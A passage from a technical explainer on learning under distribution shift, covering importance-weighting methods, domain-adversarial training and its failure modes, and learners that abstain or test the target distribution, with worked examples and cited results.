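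Kernel mean matching chooses a weight w_i for each source input x_i so that the weighted source inputs have the same average features as the target inputs z_j. It minimises

‖ (1/m) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n) Σ φ(z_j) ‖²,

where φ(x) is a long, possibly infinite, list of functions of the input, which a kernel lets the learner handle without writing it out. The weights must be non-negative and average close to 1.

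The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) instead fits a function w(x), a weighted sum of simple basis functions. It maximises the average of ln w(z_j) over target inputs while keeping the average of w(x_i) over source inputs at 1. As Kouw and Loog show, this minimises an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the reweighted source. Because KLIEP yields a function, it can also weight new source examples, such as those kept for validation.

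A third method uses a domain classifier, like the one behind the proxy A-distance. If g(x) is its estimate of the probability that x came from the target, and it saw m source and n target inputs, then

w(x) = (m/n) · g(x)/(1 − g(x)).

In a pool with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, 64% of those with a fever come from B, so the weight for fever is 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, as before. When g(x) is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a great deal. With equal samples, a classifier that outputs 0.99 where the right value is 0.999 gives a weight of 99 instead of 999. An error of less than one percentage point therefore shrinks the weight about tenfold, just as clipping it at 99 would.

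All three methods gain stability by restricting the possible weights, which biases the estimate of target error if the true ratio lies outside the restriction. *Differentially Private Domain Adaptation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2023) gives a general learning bound that covers kernel mean matching, KLIEP and bounded weights, as well as the weights that minimise discrepancy.

### When a model needs no weights

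Weighting the source examples changes what a model learns only if the model can't fit them all exactly. Suppose the true rule is y = x², but the learner fits a line through the origin, and the only inputs are 1 and 3. If both are equally common in the source, least squares gives a slope of 2.8. If 90% of target inputs are 1, the best slope for the target is 2, and weighting the source examples by 1.8 and 0.2 recovers it. But if the learner fits y = ax², then a = 1 fits both inputs exactly, and least squares finds it with or without weights.

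The second model is well specified: it contains the true rule for the label given the input. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the general argument for maximum likelihood. At every input, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss, so they also give the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs. Shimodaira had already shown that, for a well-specified model and large samples, unweighted maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods.

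Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that, under regularity conditions, no method of any kind improves on it by more than a constant factor. With m source examples, its excess loss on the target is of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/m,

up to a logarithm. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an average input from each domain reveals about the parameters. In linear regression with the Gaussian shift in 100 coordinates, the trace is 100 + |μ|² = 109, compared with 100 for no shift. The shift therefore costs the unweighted learner about 9% more data, whereas V is 8,100.

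Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. That makes the result relevant to deep learning, but it may not apply there, because the theorem needs a sample that is large compared with the number of parameters. They also prove that weighting is optimal under some kinds of misspecification if the density ratio is bounded.

### Networks that fit every training example

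A network with more parameters than training examples can usually classify all of them correctly, so it faces no trade-off for the weights to settle. The usual cross-entropy loss behaves like e^(−z) for an example with a large margin z, and

w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)).

Multiplying the loss by w has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. If training continues after the model classifies every example correctly, the margins keep growing, and the fixed offset ln w (about 5.5 for w = 256) matters less and less. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent converges in direction to the boundary with the largest minimum margin, whatever the loss weights.

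Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) to distinguish 5,000 images of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They tried 17 relative class weights, from 256:1 to 1:256, with nine random initialisations for each. The class weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect then faded. At the end, an average of 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Among models with the same class weights but different random initialisations, the figure was 78%, so changing the class weights affected predictions no more than changing the random seed.

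Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but predictions under the more extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, which helps explain why weighting had seemed to work in earlier studies. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. All these experiments weighted whole classes, so they are only indirect evidence about density ratios under covariate shift.

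Xu, Ye and Ruan gave a theory for such networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). They found that good weights can still help when training steps are limited, by moving the network toward the largest margin faster.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the exponential tail of the loss. They replaced it with a tail that falls like 1/z^α. For a linear classifier θ on separable data, where z_i(θ) is the margin of example i, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimises

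Σ w_i / z_i(θ)^α,

which depends on the weights however long training lasts. In a model of label shift with α = 1, they proved that the test error of this classifier can approach 0 while that of the largest-margin classifier stays at 1/8 or more. Their guarantee uses the cube of the usual weight. If one class is ten times rarer in training but equally common in the target, its examples get a relative weight of 1,000 instead of 10.

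They tested the new loss on cat and dog images with a 10:1 imbalance and on photographs of faces in which hair colour was correlated with gender. Each network trained until it fitted every training example. The weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy, and raising the weights to a power above 1 helped further. This refutes the idea that flexible networks must ignore weights. But the best weights were no longer density ratios, so the unbiasedness argument does not justify them. A competing loss did about 2 points better on the animal images after extensive tuning.

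Later work has not settled how useful density ratios are for deep networks. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) still describes their effect as dependent on regularisation settings unrelated to the weights. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that weights mainly affect early training. Its three experiments on covariate shift showed little difference in accuracy, perhaps because the dataset was unsuitable. Weights can still be used for evaluation, because a weighted average of a trained network's errors on held-out source examples is an unbiased estimate of its target error if the ratios are correct, though the variance may be high.

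*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) weights learned features instead of raw inputs. The method learns a small set of features from labelled source data, estimates their density ratio with a domain classifier, then trains a weighted predictor on them. If only 5 of the 100 shifted coordinates affect the label, weighting on those 5 reduces V from 8,100 to 1.57 and raises the effective sample size of a million source examples from about 120 to about 640,000.

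Estimating the ratio also becomes easier with fewer features. Jiao and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink like m^(−β/(2β+k)), where m is the sample size, k is the number of features used for weighting, and β measures how smooth the functions are. For β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with 5 features, but about 4.5 × 10^15 times as much with 100. Across six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants that differed in whether they used learned features and weights.

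The gain depends on the features retaining all the information in the input that helps predict the label. If training on the source discards information that matters in the target, the same feature values can have different label probabilities in the two domains. The covariate shift assumption then fails for the features even though it holds for the inputs, and weighting the source error by the correct density ratios no longer gives the target error. The general bound of Jiao and colleagues includes a term for this mismatch, but a learner without target labels cannot measure it.

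## How making features identical across domains can raise target error

An alternative to weighting source examples is to learn an invariant representation, meaning features whose distribution is the same in S and T. The basic bound seems to support this approach, because the divergence between identical distributions is 0. But changing the features can also increase the joint error λ, which a learner cannot measure without target labels.

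### Training features to fool a domain classifier

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. A feature extractor φ turns an input x into features z = φ(x), a label head h predicts the label from z, and a domain head g predicts from z whether the input came from S or T. Each training step works as follows:

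1. Draw a batch of labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, and compute their features.
2. Update h to lower its loss on the source labels.
3. Update g to lower its loss at telling the domains apart.
4. Update φ to lower the loss of h and raise the loss of g.

So φ and h minimise

source label loss − α · domain loss,

where α sets the strength of the penalty, while g maximises the same expression. The only unusual component is a layer between φ and g that leaves the features unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on its way back to φ.

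The domain head has the same role as the classifier used to compute the proxy A-distance. Ganin and colleagues justify the method with the original 2006 theorem. Under the corrected theorem, the domain head would need to be able to represent, for every pair of label heads, the region where the two disagree.

The method often works well. The table gives accuracy on the target domain for four image tasks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M places those digits over colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

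| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic to real road signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

However, DANN did not improve on the source-only accuracy of about 25% when adapting from MNIST to SVHN. The gains on Amazon reviews were small. Average accuracy over twelve pairs of product types rose from 76.1% to 76.3% with raw word features, and from 80.3% to 81.3% with features from an autoencoder like the one Glorot and colleagues used. The autoencoder features had raised the proxy A-distance, and DANN lowered it again.

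### The term that training does not control

For a fixed feature extractor, the basic bound becomes

ε_T(h∘φ) ≤ ε_S(h∘φ) + ½ d_HΔH(S_φ,T_φ) + λ_φ.

Here h∘φ is the whole network, H is the class of label heads, S_φ and T_φ are the source and target distributions of the features, and λ_φ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any head in H achieves on those features. DANN reduces the first two terms. Johansson and colleagues point out that fixing φ leaves fewer predictors to choose from, so λ_φ is at least as large as λ for the full class of networks. A small λ therefore does not show that the learned features are suitable.

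In an extreme case, φ maps every input to the same value. The domains are then indistinguishable, but the features are useless. The high source error would reveal this problem.

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which a low source error does not guarantee a low target error. The source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and have label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and have label 1 below 3/2. A predictor that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either domain, so λ is 0 if the class contains intervals.

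Now suppose φ adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform on [0, 1], and no domain head can tell them apart. But a feature above 1/2 now has the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and a feature below 1/2 has the reverse. Every label head is wrong about each feature value in exactly one domain, so

ε_S(h∘φ) + ε_T(h∘φ) = 1 for every h.

The joint error has risen from 0 to 1, and a head that fits the source perfectly is wrong about every target input.

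A different feature extractor would have worked. If φ replaces each source input x with −x and subtracts 1 from each target input, both domains are again uniform on [0, 1], but now features below 1/2 have label 1 in both. The two extractors do equally well on the training objective, and no amount of source labels or unlabelled target inputs can show which one to use.

Dropping a variable can have the same effect. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the source fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, the target fills the other two quarters, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is right everywhere, but one that uses the horizontal coordinate can fit the source perfectly by predicting 1 on the left and be wrong on the whole target. Covariate shift holds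 for the original inputs but not for the horizontal coordinate alone.

### A lower bound when label frequencies differ

If the labels have different frequencies in S and T, invariant features always cost accuracy. Zhao and colleagues prove this using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D_JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and M is the equal mixture of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 to 1. Its square root, d_JS, obeys the triangle inequality. For true labels Y and predicted labels Ŷ,

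d_JS(Y_S,Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Y_S,Ŷ_S) + d_JS(Ŷ_S,Ŷ_T) + d_JS(Ŷ_T,Y_T).

The head computes its predictions from the features Z, and no computation can make two distributions easier to distinguish, so the middle term is at most d_JS(Z_S,Z_T). Within each domain, the predicted share of 1s differs from the true share by at most the error, which makes the outer terms at most √ε_S and √ε_T. Since √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)),

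ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(Y_S,Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S,Z_T) )²

whenever the difference in brackets is not negative.

Suppose that 50% of source labels and 90% of target labels are 1, and that the features are identically distributed across the two domains. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions is 0.147, so the source and target errors add up to at least 0.07.

A more direct argument gives a much stronger result. With identical features, the head predicts 1 for the same share q of inputs in both domains. Its source error is at least |q − 0.5| and its target error at least |0.9 − q|, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) states this for a head with no source error, whose target error must be at least the difference in label rates. If the features are only approximately aligned,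 the lower bound on the sum is 0.4 minus the total variation distance between the source and target feature distributions.

In the label shift example, 5% of patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B are infected, so the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 15% for any classifier that uses invariant features. Fever is a useful feature partly because it is not invariant. It is more common at B, where more patients are infected. Even a perfect classifier's outputs would help a domain head tell the hospitals apart, because it would label a larger share of patients as infected at B.

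Zhao and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when the two domains use separate feature extractors. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to more than two classes and to a variant of DANN whose domain head receives the label head's predictions as well as the features. Invariance can raise target error even when the domains have equal label frequencies. In the example with intervals, both domains have 50% of each label, so the lower bound is 0, but the errors on the two domains add up to 1.

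### An upper bound with a missing assumption

Zhao and colleagues also give an upper bound that replaces λ with the difference between the labelling functions. For predictors that output 0 or 1, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

In the interval example, the last term is 1 once φ aligns the domains, so the bound correctly allows a target error of 1.

The theorem is stated for any class H. Under covariate shift the last term is 0, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small source error and matching input distributions are then enough. If the match is measured by the divergence in the theorem, this conclusion would contradict the impossibility theorem for covariate shift with a small divergence. In the earlier example of thresholds on 200 interleaved points, with a labelling function that alternates between 0 and 1, the bound on the target error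 of "always 0" would be half the divergence, 0.01, but the actual error is 1.

The appendix shows where the proof goes wrong. It uses the step

ε_T(h,f_T) ≤ ε_S(h,f_T) + ½ d_HΔH(S,T),

but the lemma behind this step covers only pairs of functions in H, and the alternating labelling function is not a threshold. The other half of the proof makes the same move with f_S. The theorem therefore needs the labelling functions to belong to H. With that assumption the contradiction disappears, because adding the alternating function to the thresholds raises half the divergence to 1.

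### Target accuracy that peaks and then falls

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four adaptation tasks using MNIST, SVHN and a third digit collection, USPS. In each task, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. When they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the full USPS collection, the decline was more pronounced, as expected from the lower bound.

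Ordinary overfitting could produce a similar curve. Ganin and colleagues found that target accuracy fell during training on three tasks with images of office objects, and the decline was far more apparent when they switched off the domain head. Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide better evidence that matching the features caused the drop. On digit tasks with an unbalanced source, DANN's accuracy fell after a few epochs, while a version that corrects for label frequencies kept improving. Without target labels, a learner cannot tell when target accuracy peaks and stop training then.

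### Lost information and missing support

Identical distributions are also more than a learner needs. If the source features cover the target features, density ratios can correct for different frequencies. Johansson and colleagues give a bound that reflects this. For the 0-1 loss, it is the sum of three terms:

- the source error, weighted by the density ratio of the features wherever the source density is above a chosen threshold, and unweighted elsewhere;
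- the extra probability that the target has over the source in regions where the source density is below that threshold and below the target density;
- the change in error that arises because the same features can go with different labels in the two domains.

A learner can estimate the first two terms but not the third. Under covariate shift, the third term is 0 if φ is invertible, meaning that the features determine the input. But an invertible φ cannot make separate supports overlap. In the interval example, φ creates overlap by sending both −0.3 and 1.7 to 0.7, although their labels differ. Johansson and colleagues suggest training φ so that a network can approximately reconstruct the input from the features, which should limit the loss of information.

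They also tested DANN with MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. The source covers this target completely, so training on source labels alone should work well. DANN did steadily worse as they removed more digits. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when the source and target label frequencies were similar, but as they diverged, it eventually did no better than training on source labels alone.

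A new label head, trained with target labels on DANN's fixed features, was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. The features had therefore kept most of the information needed to classify target images, and the main problem was that the head trained on the source assigned the wrong labels to them.

### Relaxing the alignment

Wu and colleagues replace exact alignment with a limit on the density ratio of the features. If the target density is nowhere more than 1 + β times the source density, then

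ε_T ≤ (1 + β) ε_S + the average difference between the labelling functions on the features.

For label rates of 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target, perfect classification in both domains becomes possible once 1 + β reaches 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. At that value, a source error of 2% contributes at most 3.6% to the bound.

The last term is still unknown. A feature extractor that maps target positives onto source negatives, and target negatives onto source positives, also keeps the density ratio at 1.8 or below. Wu and colleagues say this problem affects every domain-adversarial method they know of. They obtain a guarantee only by adding assumptions about how smoothly φ changes and how the inputs of each class cluster.

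### Aligning each class separately

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a condition called generalized label shift, which holds if the features of each class have the same distribution in S and T:

p_S(z | y) = p_T(z | y) for every label y.

The condition allows class frequencies to differ between domains, so it does not rule out a perfect classifier. When it holds, the source and target errors of any label head sum to at most twice its highest source error rate on any single class.

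Fever satisfies this condition at the two hospitals under label shift. The rule "infected if fever" misses 20% of infected patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the bound on the sum of its error rates at the two hospitals is 40%, while the actual sum is 22.5%. The learner can calculate this bound from source labels alone, but it needs target labels to check that the condition holds.

The method based on this condition reweights the source classes before aligning the features. It estimates the class weights from the head's errors on the source and how often the head predicts each class on the target, much as the share of patients with a fever gave the prevalence at B. In that example, the weights would be 0.20/0.05 = 4 for infected patients and 0.80/0.95, about 0.84, for the others. The domain head then compares the target features with the weighted source features.

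In one set of experiments, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. VisDA and Office-Home are collections of object images.

| Unbalanced source | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with estimated weights | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

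On the original, more balanced data, the estimated weights added between 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points to DANN's accuracy. All these figures are based on the best test accuracy reached during training, which can't be identified without target labels. Reweighting still does better, and if anything this scoring helps DANN, because its accuracy can fall late in training.

Matching the weighted features does not by itself guarantee generalized label shift. It is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains, but this is again an assumption about target labels. In the example with intervals, a head that fits the source perfectly predicts each label for half of the target, so both estimated weights are 1. The features match exactly, but the target error is 1.

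### Recent theory and tests

Later theoretical work supports this explanation. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Representation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proves that a small source error and a small discrepancy do not ensure that target features separate the classes, and it adds a constraint intended to make them do so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that adversarial alignment can lower the discrepancy while raising the joint error.

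*EmoPhone* (2026), a benchmark for detecting emotions from phone and wearable data, calls DANN the standard adversarial baseline. In *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025), DANN averaged 63.1% accuracy over twelve tasks, while three other adaptation methods averaged between 65.6% and 72.4%.

Measured performance also depends on how researchers choose a method's settings. In *SKADA-Bench* (2024), nine adaptation methods ranked above source-only training when settings were chosen without target labels, and eleven did when target labels were used.

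*MASH-Bench* (2026) tested methods for classifying the risk of mass shootings across several data sources. On the hardest source, DANN was the only method to identify any of the highest-risk cases, finding an average of 28% of them, but most of the cases it flagged were false positives.

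## Learners that may refuse when the data have shifted

The impossibility theorems apply to learners that must make a prediction for every target input. A learner that may refuse, on single inputs or on the target as a whole, can have a guarantee that holds for every distribution of target inputs. The guarantee still depends on λ, because the decision to refuse uses no target labels.

### Refusing single inputs

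Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied learners that output a predictor h together with a region of inputs on which to use it. They judge such a learner by two rates:

- the error rate, which is the probability under T that the learner accepts an input and h mislabels it;
- the rejection rate, which is the probability under S that the learner rejects an input.

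The limit on source rejections rules out a learner that avoids mistakes by rejecting everything. No useful limit on target rejections could hold for every T. For example, if hospital A treats only patients under 60 and hospital B only patients over 60, a learner trained at A may have to reject everyone at B. In general, the rejection rate under T is at most the rejection rate under S plus the total variation distance between S and T.

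Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true labelling rule is the same in both domains and belongs to H. Given a tolerance ε, it works as follows:

1. Fit h to the labelled source examples without any training errors.
2. Search H for a predictor c that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target sample, not counting inputs already rejected.
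3. If such a c exists, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

In the earlier example, source inputs were uniform on [0, 1], target inputs were uniform on [0.2, 1.2], the true threshold was 1, and the learner chose a classifier h with threshold 1.2. A threshold near 1 agrees with h on the source sample but disagrees with it on about 20% of the target. The learner therefore rejects inputs between 1 and 1.2, and its target error falls from 20% to about 0.

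The algorithm tolerates arbitrary target inputs because the true rule is always a candidate for c. The true rule and h both fit every source example, so the search cannot stop while h still mislabels more than a fraction ε of the target sample. This holds even if an adversary who knows h picks the target inputs.

The limit on rejections depends only on the source. The algorithm never rejects an example from its own source sample. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so the algorithm runs for at most 1/ε rounds. A small number of predictors in H therefore determines the rejected region, and a VC argument shows that new source inputs rarely fall inside it.

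With n examples from each domain and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most 2ε and the rejection rate at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.10, so the learner may mislabel up to 20% of target inputs. For some classes, no learner can make the two rates shrink faster than √(d/n), even with unlimited target inputs. Without shift, a learner whose class contains the true rule achieves an error rate of roughly d/n.

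*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits the same researchers with proving that the learner also needs to see the target inputs before it decides what to reject. Otherwise, an adversary could find one mistake and repeat it. In an experiment with handwritten letters, half of the target consisted of almost identical copies of one misclassified image per letter. SelectiveNet, a network that learns what to reject from source data alone, had an error rate of 77% on this target. A simpler method trained a classifier to tell source from target inputs and rejected the inputs that looked most like target inputs. With a suitable cut-off, it kept both rates low.

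The assumption about the true rule is essential. In the example with 200 interleaved points, every source point has the label 0 and every target point may have the label 1. A threshold that agrees with "always 0" on the source can disagree with it on only one target point, so the learner accepts at least 99% of the target points and may be wrong on every point it accepts. Refusal therefore removes the need for a small divergence, but λ must still be small. Even a modest λ limits what refusal can achieve, because if the best predictor in H has an error of up to η in both domains, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

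### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner make a single decision about the target. It receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either rejects or accepts and outputs a predictor h. In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, the source inputs follow a known distribution, and the learner must meet two conditions:

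- **Soundness.** For every T, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then ε_T(h) ≤ ψ(λ) + ε. Here ψ is a fixed function, usually a constant multiple of λ.
- **Completeness.** If S and T have the same input distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

A learner can meet both conditions by estimating the discrepancy and rejecting if it is large. This needs only a moderate number of samples, but Klivans and colleagues point out that every known algorithm for it takes exponential time, even for halfspaces (linear classifiers).

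The alternative is to compare moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. With labels written as −1 and 1, the method is:

1. Choose a degree k.
2. Compute the average over the target sample of every product of up to 2k coordinates.
3. Reject if any of these averages differs from its source value by more than a small tolerance.
4. Otherwise accept, fit a polynomial p of degree at most k to the source labels by least squares, and output the sign of p(x).

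The proof uses the fact that the squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k. Its average depends only on the moments in step 2, so if the test accepts, the average is nearly the same in both domains.

The true rule f is not a polynomial, but for many classes it lies between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the source, with p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) at every x. The gap must then be small on the target too. Since p is close to p_down on the source, it is also close to p_down on the target, and therefore to f.

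Running times grow quickly with the accuracy required. The table gives them for halfspaces in d dimensions with Gaussian source inputs. It omits logarithmic factors in the last exponent for each kind of refusal. The times for refusing single inputs come from *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024). Rejectron's search is believed to be intractable for halfspaces in general, but the Gaussian assumption makes a faster method possible.

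| What the learner may refuse | Class and assumption | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole target | Halfspaces through the origin, any λ | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Whole target | All halfspaces, λ = 0 | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Whole target | All halfspaces, any λ | d^O(1/ε²) |
| Single inputs | All halfspaces, λ = 0 | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Single inputs | All halfspaces, any λ | d^O(1/ε⁴) |

When λ = 0, Klivans and colleagues treat two cases separately. If both labels are common enough in the source, the learner can locate the boundary accurately, and it rejects if too many target inputs lie where their label is still uncertain. If almost every source example has the same label, the boundary is far from the centre in an unknown direction. The learner uses moments of degree about log(1/ε) to check that few target inputs are far out in any direction and, if so, predicts the common label everywhere.

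These results have two main weaknesses. First, the general theorem for moment matching bounds target error by 32λ + ε, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3%. Second, the source inputs must follow a convenient known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and real images and medical records do not.

For some classes, certifying a predictor is much harder than learning it. One example is the class of monotone functions of d yes-or-no features, whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when a feature switches on. For large d, any TDS learner with ε and δ of at most 0.1 needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from one of the domains, even when λ = 0. Ordinary learning to a fixed accuracy takes time of about 2^√d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The same gap exists for convex sets with Gaussian inputs.

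### What a test on inputs can detect

The earlier example with two rapid tests shows how moment matching works. Write each result as 1 for positive and −1 for negative, so that a patient's results are x₁ and x₂. At hospital A the results always agree and are always right, and the learner happens to choose the predictor that copies test 2. The squared difference between the two tests is

(x₁ − x₂)² = 2 − 2x₁x₂,

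so the average of x₁x₂ shows how often they disagree. It is 1 at hospital A. The table gives three possible targets, in each of which half the patients are positive on each test.

| Target | Average of x₁x₂ | Decision | Target error | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results agree and are right | 1 | accept | 0 | 0 |
| Results disagree and test 1 is right | −1 | reject | 1 | 0 |
| Results agree and are wrong | 1 | accept | 1 | 1 |

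The third target could arise if a software update swapped the codes for "infected" and "healthy" in the records. The inputs have the same distribution as at hospital A, so completeness requires the learner to accept, and all of its predictions are then wrong. Soundness still holds because λ is 1.

Klivans and colleagues use this kind of reversal to prove that the dependence on λ is unavoidable. If H contains the opposite of each of its predictors, then for any constant c below 1 and small enough ε, no TDS learner can guarantee a target error of cλ + ε. A learner's decision to accept is therefore evidence only about the inputs, and the risk that the labelling rule has changed remains in λ.

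### Shift multiaccuracy

For classes with suitable polynomials, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had reduced the bound on target error to λ plus the best source error in H plus a small term. In November 2026, Stavropoulos removed the best source error in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is

SMAE(h) = sup over f in H of [ε_T(h,f) − ε_S(f)].

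It is small if, for every f in H, h disagrees with f on the target no more often than f is wrong on the source. Computing it requires source labels and target inputs but no target labels. Replacing T with S gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MAE(h). With d_h(S,T) for the disparity discrepancy, which depends on the learner's predictor, two inequalities hold:

SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + d_h(S,T),

ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

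The first follows from the definitions of MAE(h) and d_h(S,T). For the second, let h* be the best joint predictor. The target error of h is at most ε_T(h,h*) + ε_T(h*), and ε_T(h,h*) is at most SMAE(h) + ε_S(h*). The source and target errors of h* add up to λ. In the example with two rapid tests, the SMAE of copying test 2 is 0, 1 and 0 for the three targets, and adding λ gives the exact target error each time.

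Combining the two inequalities gives

ε_T(h) ≤ MAE(h) + d_h(S,T) + λ.

The earlier bound used ε_S(h) instead of MAE(h). The value of ε_S(h) can never be lower than the best source error in H, but MAE(h) can be close to 0 even when every predictor in H is often wrong, provided h is allowed to make random choices.

Suppose the learner has no information about individual patients, 30% of them are infected, and H contains only "always healthy" and "always infected". "Always healthy" has a source error of 30%. A predictor that calls a random 30% of patients infected disagrees with each member of H exactly as often as that member is wrong, so its MAE is 0. If there is no shift, λ is 60%, and the bound is 90% for "always healthy" and 60% for the random predictor. But the random predictor is wrong 42% of the time, compared with 30% for "always healthy", so it is less accurate despite its lower bound.

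Stavropoulos also proves that SMAE(h) is the largest amount by which the target error of h can exceed λ, over all ways of labelling the target inputs. Any bound that adds λ to a quantity computed without target labels must therefore be at least λ + SMAE(h).

Requiring SMAE(h) ≤ ε as the soundness condition gives a stricter form of TDS learning. The number of examples it needs depends on the Rademacher complexity of H on the source inputs. If this complexity is at most ε for samples of size m, then about m examples are enough for an error of order ε, up to factors polynomial in 1/ε. If the complexity at sample size m is above a constant multiple of ε, every learner needs at least on the order of √m examples. This lower bound assumes that m is at least of order 1/ε² and that H contains the constant predictors and the opposite of each predictor. The proof shows that this form of TDS learning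 is essentially equivalent to ordinary learning combined with a test of whether the average output of any predictor in H differs between the two domains.

The stricter condition also gives a stronger computational lower bound. For halfspaces with Gaussian source inputs, statistical query algorithms, which use data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does, need time d^Ω(1/ε). The proof turns a stricter TDS learner with error ε into an ordinary learner whose error exceeds the best in H by order √ε. Ordinary learning to within ε of the best was already known to need time d^Ω(1/ε²), and substituting √ε for ε gives the new bound. The best known algorithm takes time d^O(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

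### The cost of rejecting harmless shifts

Completeness prevents needless rejection only if the input distributions are identical. At hospital B, the higher fever rate alone would make an accurate moment test reject, even though "always healthy" is still the better of the two predictors under covariate shift.

Moment tests can also react to tiny changes. Suppose the source inputs are standard normal and the target replaces one input in a thousand with the value 10. No predictor's error can change by more than about 0.1 percentage points, but the average of x⁴ rises from 3 to about 13.

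Goel and colleagues therefore require the learner to accept whenever the total variation distance is at most a chosen θ. Their test checks only that, for each polynomial p of degree at most k, the average of p(x)² on the target is at most a fixed multiple of its average on the source. If some p fails this check, there is a cut-off above which values of p(x)² are far more common in the target than in the source. The learner removes the inputs above the cut-off and repeats the check, and it rejects the whole target only if it has to remove too much. If it accepts, the target error is at most a constant times λ, plus 2θ + ε. For halfspaces, the running times match those of the original tests.

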